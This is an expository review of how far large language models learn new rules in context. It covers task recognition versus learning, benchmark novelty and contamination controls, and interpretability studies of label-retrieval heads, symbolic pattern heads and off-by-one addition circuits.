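# Learning new rules from a few examples: how far large language models generalise in context

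## What it means to learn a rule in context, and how novelty is tested

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task that the prompt sets out through examples or experience, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, a user types three French words with their English translations, then a fourth French word, and the model supplies the English. This is not very puzzling, because the training text included plenty of French and English. It would be more puzzling if a model learned a rule that no training text contained, such as a private cipher, a sorting scheme with made-up labels, or the rules of a game whose controls have unexpected effects. How far models can learn such rules from a few examples is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because nobody can read through a modern training set to check what it leaves out.

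Software cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Common words usually stay whole and rare ones break into fragments. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), shows the city name "Leiden" split into "Lei" and "den". In pretraining, the first and largest training run, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights after errors. Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that combine attention with simple feed-forward networks. The attention in each layer is divided among several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the prompt to the current one. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. One much-studied kind of attention head, the induction head, finds earlier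 occurrences of the current token and copies what came next, as Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) explain in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. This would help with a prompt full of worked examples, but copying alone is not enough to apply a rule such as doubling a number.

The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. The paper describes pretraining as an outer loop, in which the model builds up a broad range of skills, and in-context learning as an inner loop, in which the model adapts to a task within a single prompt. It also defines terms for prompts by the number of demonstrations they contain, where a demonstration is one worked example, such as an input with its correct output. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and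 no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has several. For GPT-3, several typically meant 10 to 100, because no more would fit in the model's limit of 2,048 tokens.

Many newer systems are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Such a model can list candidate rules and check them against the demonstrations in the prompt. This still counts as in-context learning because the model's weights stay fixed.

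### Recognising a task or learning one

A few demonstrations could help a model in two ways. In task recognition, the model uses them to identify a task that it already learned in pretraining. In task learning, it uses them to acquire an input-output mapping that pretraining did not supply. Brown and colleagues placed the possibilities on a spectrum, from test prompts that look just like the training data, through familiar tasks in an unfamiliar format, to skills learned entirely afresh. They suspected that different tasks sit at different points on this spectrum. They held that translation had to be learned in pretraining, but thought that unscrambling words or using nonsense words was more likely to be learned afresh.

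Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the contrast into something testable. Under pure recognition, they proposed, the model uses the demonstration inputs and the demonstration outputs but makes no use of which output goes with which input. In symbols, with x for inputs and y for outputs:

p(y | x_test, pairs (x₁, y₁) … (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x_test, inputs x₁ … x_K, outputs y₁ … y_K)

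A run of film reviews, together with a run of "positive" and "negative", is enough to reveal that the task is sentiment classification. The model can then fall back on what it already knows about sentiment, and shuffling the labels among the reviews should do little harm. Under task learning the pairing carries the information, so shuffling should be ruinous. (Usage varies a little. For Yang and colleagues, recognition covers only identifying the set of possible labels.)

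The two explanations part company most sharply when the rule is new. A common formal version of recognition treats the model as a Bayesian reasoner choosing among the tasks t that pretraining covered:

p(t | demonstrations) ∝ p(t) × p(demonstrations | t)

Here p(t) is the weight that pretraining gave to the task. If that weight is zero, the product stays zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains. A recogniser given a new rule should therefore fail by settling on a similar, familiar rule and applying it with perfect consistency. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, describe this as one possible outcome for a model given a task outside its training range. A learner should instead get closer to the new rule as it sees more informative demonstrations.

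This test is not clean, because tasks can be divided into parts. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, accept that a Bayesian recogniser cannot select a task of zero weight, but argue that it may not need to if the task breaks down into steps that pretraining covered, because the model can carry out those steps in sequence. Their analysis takes the breakdown as given, so it does not explain how a model would find it. Errors also accumulate across the steps, so one unreliable step can spoil the result. Still, their point makes it hard to draw a strict line between learning and recognition. A model that reverses a word and then shifts each letter by one could be described as learning a new rule or as recognising two old ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model in their own experiments that appears to learn a new mapping may be tracing the pattern back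 to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. Brown and colleagues add that nobody is sure how much humans learn from scratch either. The distinction is best used to classify behaviour, specifically how accuracy responds to changes in the prompt, while the model's inner workings are studied separately.

### When the examples settle the rule

Suppose a prompt shows 2→4 and then asks for the output for 3. "Double", "add two" and "square" all fit the example, but they give 6, 5 and 9 for 3. A second example such as 3→9 would therefore show which of the three rules is meant.

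| Rule | Output for 2 | Output for 0 | Output for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Add two | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Square | 4 | 0 | 9 |

Adding 0→0 eliminates "add two" but not the other two rules. Adding 3→6 leaves only "double". Repeating 2→4 a hundred times eliminates none of them, so which demonstrations the prompt contains matters more than how many.

Doubling fits all three pairs, 0→0, 2→4 and 3→6, but so does x³ − 5x² + 8x. Adding the pair 4→8 would rule out this cubic, which gives 16 for an input of 4, but a more complicated polynomial would fit all four pairs. No finite set of examples rules out every alternative. A rule is therefore identifiable only relative to a stated class of rules, when the demonstrations rule out every other candidate in that class. The pairs 2→4 and 3→6 identify doubling within the class {double, add two, square}, but not within the class of all polynomials.

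Tong and colleagues use a statistical version of the condition. Any two distinct tasks must generate demonstrations with different distributions. Formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when they are identical, must be above zero. The table shows how this can fail. If a prompt's inputs are all 0 or 2, "double" and "square" generate the same demonstrations, so the divergence is zero and more examples will not help. Where the condition holds and pretraining covered the task, their theorem shows that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, down to a floor that reflects how far the real model departs from the ideal Bayesian one. The rate depends on the task that is hardest to distinguish from the correct one.

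When demonstrations fit two rules, a model can make a sensible inference and still be marked wrong, or be marked right for following a rule the tester never had in mind. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built identifiability into HERO'S JOURNEY, a text-adventure benchmark, for this reason.

### New inputs and new rules

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and its test data. Two kinds matter most here.

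In an input shift, the inputs change but the rule that links them to outputs stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines it the same way. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives a simple example in which a model is trained on prompts whose inputs are mostly positive numbers, then tested on negative ones, with the labels generated in the same way throughout.

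In a task shift, the rule itself changes. For example, a small model might train only on rules of the form "multiply by w", with w between 1 and 3, and then be given demonstrations of "multiply by −5". The inputs may be the same numbers as before, but they now map to different outputs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) also distinguishes query shift, in which the final question comes from a different distribution than the inputs in the demonstrations.

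"New task" is also ambiguous. It can mean a rule that never came up in training but lies within the range that training covered, such as "multiply by 2.37", or a rule outside that range, such as "multiply by −5". Much theory addresses only the first case, where training and test tasks are drawn independently from one distribution. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) treats the second as a separate problem that needs its own error bounds. A model could succeed on 2.37 by filling in gaps between known rules, but success on −5 is harder to explain that way.

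When experimenters train a small model on synthetic data, they choose the training range and can measure how far the test examples are from it. Large language models have no such documented range, so testers have to use indirect methods to make tasks novel.

### How testers make a task new

Researchers use five main controls to test novelty: invented words, swapped labels, newly built environments, hidden test sets and searches for contamination. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Each control rules out only some explanations of a good score.

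Inventing words is the oldest and easiest way to make a test novel. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definition of a "Gigamuru", supposedly a Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence that used the word. The model cannot have memorised sentences about Gigamurus, but it does know about musical instruments and what people do with them. The test therefore rules out recall of the word, while the concept remains fully familiar. Similarly, if a prompt sorts film reviews into "foo" and "bar", the labels are new, but the model may already know how to sort reviews that way. Arbitrary symbols are also not always neutral. Pan and colleagues found that even "0" is somewhat associated with "negative", so they randomly reassigned symbols to classes for every prompt.

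Swapping the labels makes the demonstrations conflict with the model's prior knowledge. If the prompt consistently marks glowing reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive", the model must follow the demonstrations rather than the labels' ordinary meanings to answer correctly. A good score therefore rules out the possibility that the model ignored how reviews were paired with labels. It does not show that the model learned the mapping from scratch, because reversing the usual answer is already a familiar idea. A related control assigns the labels at random, so the pairs carry no information about the rule and any accuracy above chance must come from recognising a task the model already knows.

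Building an environment from scratch goes further, because the objects, the mechanics and the goal can all be new at once. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games that the foundation's own studio made for this purpose, without letters, numerals or cultural conventions such as green for "go". To test novelty, the developers asked whether a single program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions joined end to end. If so, the games probably shared too much. This is an ingenious check, but it compares the foundation's games only with one another, so the designers had to judge for themselves how much the games resembled existing video games. The games also assume gravity, symmetry and objects that persist, so what is new in them is largely the combination, and the argument of Tong and colleagues about composing known steps applies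 here.

Hidden test sets keep the developer from seeing the questions, so the model cannot have trained on those exact items, but it may still have trained on thousands of similar ones. The foundation now thinks that this happened with its earlier grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whose private items resembled the public ones. During a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used the correct colour code of the puzzles (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. An earlier report from the foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), adds that the foundation could not determine whether the exposure was accidental or deliberate. The colour code is good evidence that puzzle data was in the training set, but it does not show how much that raised the score.

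In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) further trained a model on rewritten versions of half the items in a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose about as much on the held-out half as on the half used for training. Accuracy did not rise on a comparison benchmark, but that is a weak control because the model scored near chance on it. Even so, holding items back does not prevent a model from improving on them through practice on items of the same type.

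The remaining method is to search the training data. Brown and colleagues flagged any test item that shared a run of roughly thirteen words with GPT-3's training text, then compared the score on the unflagged items with the score on the full set. This search raised false alarms. It flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension datasets, but in every overlap the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage and not the question-answer pairs. Searches also miss what Spiesberger and colleagues call semantic duplicates, training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model all it needs to solve it. No standard filter they ran removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they had found for two programming benchmarks. A match can therefore prove contamination, but the absence of one is little evidence that an item is new. Searching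 also requires access to the training data, which Spiesberger and colleagues had because they chose Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public.

To check whether a closed model has memorised test items, auditors can reword the items and see whether its score drops. The rewording has to change the text the model memorised. In *CleanScore* (2026), an audit reworded multiple-choice questions but left the answer options unchanged, and it failed to detect deliberate contamination that had raised a model's score by 49 points.

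A harness is the software around a model that controls the model's input, memory and tools. Changing the harness can change the score even if the model stays the same. A human baseline is people's performance on the same tasks. It means little unless the testers state whom they recruited and which statistic they report, such as the average, the median or the best score.

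## Labelling sentences with invented words

The simplest case is a prompt that pairs short texts with made-up labels. In the example below, modelled on a prompt from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), texts about food are labelled "foo" and words of praise are labelled "bar". The model has to label the text about steak.

| Line | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The omelette was full of melted cheese | foo |
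| 2 | a wonderful, moving film | bar |
| 3 | a real joy to read | bar |
| 4 | The pancakes came with hot syrup | foo |
| New | The steak rested on a warm plate | ? |

In the actual prompts, an arrow separates each text from its label, and each prompt ends with an arrow. Nothing in pretraining ties "foo" to food, so a model that gets many such prompts right must be using the pairs in the prompt. In 2022 it was still unclear whether models used the pairs at all. Gao and Gao traced how three small language models use them.

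### Whether models use the pairs

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 demonstrations of ordinary tasks such as sentiment analysis, then replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set. They tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, with two methods of scoring the answers. Scores fell by at most about 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average for classification. Other changes did more damage. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points under one of the scoring methods. The models apparently took the kind of text, the available labels and the format from the demonstrations, and relied on pretraining for the link between text and label, a process called task recognition.

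Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn from pairs, though, because they contain no rival rule to learn. Labels that are always wrong are a better test, and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10% on classification when given them. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse.

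In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in every demonstration but scored the answers against the original labels. A model that ignored the reversal would keep its usual score, and one that followed it perfectly would score close to zero. The average score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 across several two-class tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models, even the largest, did not fall below chance, so the reversed labels could make them stop relying on the usual meanings but could not make them adopt the opposite ones.

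The same researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much of their accuracy, but large ones lost little. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, two earlier versions of OpenAI's Codex scored around chance, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80%. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, helped Google's PaLM models with invented labels but made them worse at following reversed ones. The tuned models' accuracy against the original labels never fell below chance, whereas an untuned PaLM model's fell to 31%.

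### Copying heads and task vectors

These experiments measured behaviour, while Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked inside the models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, they proposed that induction heads are the mechanism behind most in-context learning. An induction head depends on a helper head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada". At "Lovelace", the helper has recorded that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head finds the position with that record and makes "Lovelace" a more likely next token.

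The evidence for this proposal is causal in small models, where removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but mostly correlational in large ones. Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, and copying improves this score whether or not the model can learn a task. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights and excluded every token that an induction head could predict from the training objective. The model became much worse at repeating random sequences. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks, with the correct answer kept out of the demonstrations, it averaged 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for a model trained normally.

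Literal copying would not label the sentence about the steak, because that sentence has not appeared before. To help, an attention head would have to find earlier lines of the same kind. Olsson and colleagues found such a head in a model with 13 billion weights. Their prompt labelled each line by its pair of categories, for example 0 for a month and an animal or 3 for a colour and a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions.

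Two papers from 2023 report a different mechanism, which they found with activation patching. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. In activation patching, the researcher saves activations from one run, writes them over the activations in a run on a different input, and observes the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If the answer moves toward that of the first run, the patched activations carried something that affects the answer.

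In an example from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), the model processes "Apple → Red", "Lime → Green" and a dummy item, "Plum →". The researchers save the activation vector at the last arrow, partway through the layers. They then give the model only "Corn →" and patch in the saved vector, which should lead it to answer "Yellow". Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy. Without the patch, accuracy was 10–20%.

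Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, located attention heads that carry such a vector. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of ten heads and added the result to the model's activations on prompts with shuffled labels. This raised accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, from 39.1% to 90.8%, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no demonstrations. They counted only items that the model gets right with ten ordinary demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later disabled function-vector heads and induction heads, and found that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy.

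These vectors fit task recognition well. Models learn antonyms and capitals during pretraining, and Todd and colleagues argue that the vector triggers a procedure without carrying it out. It is less clear how the vector forms, though *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. In the steak prompt, the model has no ready-made procedure for "foo" and "bar", so it has to store the pairs somewhere.

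### From the demonstrations to the answer

Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in their base versions, before any instruction tuning. They scored each prompt by its margin:

margin = ln p(correct label) − ln p(other label)

The margin is in nats, so a margin of 2 means the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other one.

In most of their experiments, they patched activations between twin prompts, which are identical token for token except in one place. They also used ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many prompts, removing whatever was specific to the prompt. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. In a third method, steering, they added a chosen direction to the activations, at the strength that occurs naturally in the model, and compared the effect with that of a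 random direction.

The first stage stores each text's class at its label. In the steak prompt, about twenty middle-layer heads, which Gao and Gao call writers, do this by attending from each label back to its own text. At every position, an attention head computes a key and a value. Later positions attend most to the keys that match their own search vector, and copy the corresponding values. Once the class is stored, the "foo" after the omelette text has the key "food" and the value "foo".

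Two kinds of twin prompt separate the key from the value. One swaps the two labels throughout the prompt, and the other replaces the text of one demonstration with a text of the opposite class. The table gives the change in Qwen's margin, in nats, for the whole twin and for patches to only the keys or only the values that eight of the label-reading heads use at the labels.

| Difference between the twins | Whole twin | Keys patched | Values patched |
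|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One text changed to the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The label's identity affects the answer through the attention values, and the class of the text affects it through the keys. Replacing a text with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the keys seem to carry little besides the class that affects the answer. The evidence for individual writer heads is weaker, since none carries more than 5% of the effect and ablating six named ones had no more effect than ablating six random heads.

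The model also has to classify the text about the steak. In Qwen, two attention heads do much of this classification at the final arrow. Replacing their outputs with those from a twin prompt, whose new text belongs to the other class, produced 40% of the change that the twin's text causes. The other two models spread this step over many heads.

Then about ninety upper-layer heads, called readers, attend from the final arrow to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy them. For the steak sentence, they attend more to the two "foo"s. Ablating twenty readers in Qwen reduced the margin by 0.74 nats on fresh prompts with twelve demonstrations, more than the usual margin of 0.68, while ablating twenty random heads changed almost nothing. Ablating any single reader reduced the margin by at most 0.09 nats.

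Gao and Gao measured how much of the answer passes through the readers by using twins that differ in the class of one demonstration. They patched only the outputs of the same number of readers, twenty, at the final arrow. With rare invented words as labels, this moved Qwen's margin by −1.08 nats, out of −1.80 for the whole twin. With labels like "foo" and "bar", it moved the margin by −0.54 out of −0.95. About 60% of the class flip in Qwen therefore passes through these twenty heads, compared with roughly all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama.

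### The gate and the brakes

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. In these models it attends to the first position in the prompt, the attention sink. The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels is

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

where N is the number of labels in the prompt, n is the number whose class matches the new text, L is the score of a matching label, S is the score of the sink and r is the contribution of all other positions. Labels that do not match have a score of 0. In the steak prompt, N is 4 and n is 2. With made-up scores of L = 2 and S = 3, and r set to 0, the matching labels get 40% of the attention. If S drops to 1, they get 76%.

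The formula is just the definition of attention with the terms grouped, so Gao and Gao tested whether constants fitted to a head on some prompts predict its behaviour on others. The constants did fairly well on prompts with a single demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. They failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, so extra demonstrations share it instead of increasing it.

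A signal that some label has repeated, which Gao and Gao call the gate, lowers S. Qwen retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated tokens, and later heads pool this information at the final arrow. On four-line prompts like the one about the steak, one reader put 21% of its attention on the sink when labels repeated and 91% when all four labels were different.

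Steering gives causal evidence for the gate. Adding the repeat signal to prompts without repeats lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels' score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Adding random directions instead changed it by at most 0.2 nats. But when Gao and Gao removed the signal from the inputs that twenty readers use to search, the effect on the answer shrank by only a quarter to a third, so much of the gate's influence remains unexplained. The repeat detectors are also less clear-cut outside Qwen. Ablating them in SmolLM3 raised the margin on prompts without repeats, perhaps because those heads have other functions.

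It may seem odd for a model to neglect a perfectly usable example just because its label occurs once. Gao and Gao suspect that in ordinary text a set of labels that never repeat is poor evidence of a consistent rule. They tested this on a tiny transformer with 3.4 million weights. When retrieval paid off on every training prompt, no gate formed. When they made the correct label unpredictable on prompts without repeats, a gate formed in all four of the training runs that learned the task. (A fifth run did not learn it.)

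The last group, about two dozen heads called brakes, makes the model less likely to choose the most recent label. In the steak prompt that label is "foo", the correct answer, so the readers must have a stronger effect than the brakes. Ablating 24 brakes in Qwen raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but left the model biased toward whichever label came last. The brakes therefore seem to correct the readers' preference for recent lines. Gao and Gao had predicted that training on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the brakes, but the training left them unchanged.

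A further test kept the outputs of the named heads and replaced those of all the others at the final arrow. In Qwen, a set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. A later search expanded the set to 189 heads, which gave a larger margin than the intact model's because many of the excluded heads reduce it. The test covers only how the model reads the stored pairs, not how it stores them, because everything before the final arrow ran normally.

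The result also depends on what replaces the missing outputs. The named heads did better than random ones only when the replacements came from closely matched prompts, not when they were averages from ordinary text. Such sensitivity is common. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or corruption method can change conclusions about which components matter. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that a patch can work by activating a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use. The agreement between several kinds of intervention is therefore more persuasive here than any one percentage.

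### Labels that already have a meaning

Gao and Gao also used real words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then exchanged them as Wei and colleagues had done. With natural labels, the demonstrations and the meanings of the words favour the same answer. With reversed labels they conflict. The two margins can therefore be split into a part R that follows the demonstrations and a part P that follows the meanings:

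R = (natural margin + reversed margin) / 2

P = (natural margin − reversed margin) / 2

| Qwen3 base model | Natural margin | Reversed margin | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

When the labels are reversed, the smallest model gives the two labels almost equal probability, while the largest gives the label that follows the demonstrations nearly three times the probability of the other. All four sizes have readers, brakes and a working gate, so following reversed labels does not seem to require a component that small models lack. Both influences grow with size, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster. This is a plausible explanation of what Wei and colleagues observed, but the evidence comes from a single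 model family and only goes up to 8 billion weights, far below the 540 billion of their largest PaLM model.

### How much of the rule is new

The rule in the steak prompt has two steps, from the text to its class and from the class to its label. The prompt supplies the second step. Without it, the model would have no basis for choosing between "foo" and "bar", so this is task learning by Pan and colleagues' test. But there is little to learn, because the two classes, food and praise, can be matched to the labels in only two ways, and one demonstration is logically enough to show which is right.

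The classes, such as food and praise, come from pretraining. They need not depend on meaning. In one of Gao and Gao's prompt sets, the texts are strings of nonsense words and the class is their ending, "-om" or "-ak". Some classes never became usable, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. These included whether a word has an even or odd number of letters, the third letter of a word and rules about digits. Gao and Gao found no simple (linear) representation of any of these classes at the final arrow. When they wrote a class signal into the activations by hand on such prompts, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The later stages could evidently use a class once it was present, which suggests that these prompts failed because the class was missing, but the link between representation and failure is still a correlation.

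Even a correct answer does not fully show which rule the model used. In the steak prompt, as in the original it imitates, the food lines are capitalised full sentences and the praise lines are uncapitalised fragments. The steak line is also a capitalised full sentence, so these four demonstrations cannot show whether the model followed the rule "full sentence" or "about food".

Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval. They found no computation that resembles fitting a rule or taking a step of gradient descent, the error-reducing procedure that some researchers see in small transformers trained on linear functions. They limit the claim to prompts with two classes, short sentences, mostly single-token labels and at most twelve demonstrations. It does not cover instructions or long answers.

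Models sometimes appear to infer the class boundary too. Wei and colleagues gave Codex models lists of 16 numbers, each labelled according to whether it fell above or below an undisclosed linear threshold. With 16 demonstrations per class, the largest model beat chance by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer transformers specifically to separate two classes of random points, with a new boundary in every prompt. On one version of the task, the transformers reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for the best possible rule. In another version, both classes could be shifted together by a random amount. The transformers' outputs had a correlation of 0.86 with the ideal ones, but this fell to 0.57 when the shifts went well beyond the training range.

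## Abstract patterns and altered arithmetic carried to new items

When a prompt labels sentences "foo" and "bar", the demonstrations contain the correct answer, and the model only has to copy the right label. A stricter test leaves the answer out, so the model has to apply the rule to items that don't appear in the demonstrations. It can do this reliably only if it represents the rule separately from the examples. Researchers have looked inside models for signs of such a representation, using patterns of repeated words, altered arithmetic, and relations among people with made-up names.

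### Patterns of repeated words

If a prompt contains the lines "lamp, river, lamp" and "stone, cloud, stone" and ends with "glove, piano", the next word should be "glove", because the third word of each line repeats the first. Researchers call this pattern ABA. In the ABB pattern, the third word repeats the second. In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on such rules and used the results to argue that human thought involves symbols.

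Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, 2,000 such prompts, each with two demonstrations and randomly chosen words. The model completed 95% of them correctly. A model that repeated either word of the last line at random would get half of them right, so this result is a little less impressive than it sounds. But because the words were random, the model could get no help from their usual associations.

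The researchers propose that the model uses different attention heads in each of three stages. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn words into variables. At the second "lamp", they find the matching earlier word and pass on its place in the line, so the model treats this "lamp" as a repeat of the first item, or A. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern over these variables. They attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of each finished line and predict that another A comes next. In the late layers, retrieval heads turn the variable back into a word by finding the A of the unfinished line, "glove", and copying it.

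To test this, Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts that used the same words in different roles. The table illustrates this with one demonstration instead of two.

| Prompt | Demonstration | Unfinished line | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp, river, lamp | glove, piano | glove |
| ABB | river, lamp, lamp | piano, glove | glove |
| ABA, with roles patched in from ABB | lamp, river, lamp | glove, piano | piano |

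Both demonstrations end in "lamp", and the answer to both original prompts is "glove". The demonstrations differ in whether the last "lamp" repeats the first word or the second. If the patched activations carried only words, the answer should remain "glove", but if they carried roles, the model should shift toward "piano", which is wrong for both original prompts. It did shift toward "piano" when the patch covered early layers at the end of each demonstration, or middle layers at the end of the prompt. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one type soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. A control that disabled the lowest-scoring heads instead had to disable almost every head in the model to reach zero.

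The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two types of head were somewhat alike when the words matched, though they were most alike when the roles matched. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on what it is reasoning about. They also found that the symbolic induction heads largely coincide with the heads that produce function vectors (the two scores have a correlation of 0.82) and are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads (0.13).

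Llama3's training text surely contains many ABA patterns, so these results cannot show how the ability arises. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences of this kind. In some training sets, certain tokens played only the A role and others only the B role, so a network could succeed by memorising each token's role without comparing any tokens. The test reversed these roles. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained only on fixed-role tokens were nearly perfect on ordinary prompts but failed the reversed ones. With larger vocabularies, they passed both, perhaps because learning to compare two tokens is easier than memorising the roles of thousands.

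Variety in the rules helped too. Li and Webb swapped the stored role inside each network and counted how often the answer changed to the one the opposite rule would give. With 100 tokens, this happened on 5% of prompts after training on two rules and on 95% after training on ten. Simple networks with no attention also developed exchangeable roles, so these roles do not require a transformer. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama3 did, but applied the rule differently. They had also trained on the rules used in the test, so passing the reversed test shows that they coped with an input shift, not that they learned a new rule from the prompt.

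### One more than the sum

Identity patterns only require the model to repeat a word, but off-by-one addition requires it to calculate. Given 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, a model that follows the demonstrations should complete 3+3 with 7, while one that uses ordinary arithmetic will answer 6.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) tested six models released in 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on 100 problems with numbers up to 999. The correct answer was never the answer to a demonstration, so a model could not succeed by copying one. All six models learned the rule to some extent and improved with more demonstrations. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight.

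The researchers then traced the extra "+1" through Gemma-2 9B, one of Google's models. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activations affect only a chosen part of the model. The replacements came from a prompt with ordinary sums. For the example above, the account they arrived at runs as follows:

- At the first equals sign, the early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 2, but the next token is 3. At that 3, eight heads attend back to the equals sign and register the discrepancy. They do the same at the 5 in the second sum.
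- At the last equals sign, the early layers prepare 6. Six other heads, which Ye and colleagues call function induction heads, attend back to the 3 and the 5, pick up the discrepancy and write "+1" into the activations. This makes 7 more likely.
- Four heads in the last two layers help to settle the contest between 6 and 7. Their combined effect favours 6, so the function induction heads have to outweigh them.

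The first two steps resemble an induction head and its helper, except that they carry a function instead of a token.

With sixteen demonstrations and single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 got 86% of the problems right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those from ordinary sums, its accuracy fell to 0% and it gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting the outputs to zero had the same effect, so the result does not depend on using outputs from ordinary sums, which could themselves push the model toward ordinary answers. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

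A further experiment separated the "+1" from addition. The researchers took the outputs of nine heads (the six and three weaker ones) from off-by-one problems and added them to the model's processing of prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the correct answer is 3. Together, the outputs favoured 4. Each head contributed only part of the function. For an input x, one promoted x + 1, another promoted every digit above x, and a third suppressed x. This is good evidence that Gemma-2 represents the "+1" separately from the sums that illustrated it. The account is incomplete, however, because the circuit alone reproduces only 78% of the difference between the model's ordinary and off-by-one behaviour and leaves out the feed-forward layers. In Llama-2 7B, which solved only 6% of the single-digit problems, the corresponding heads produce something closer to "+2".

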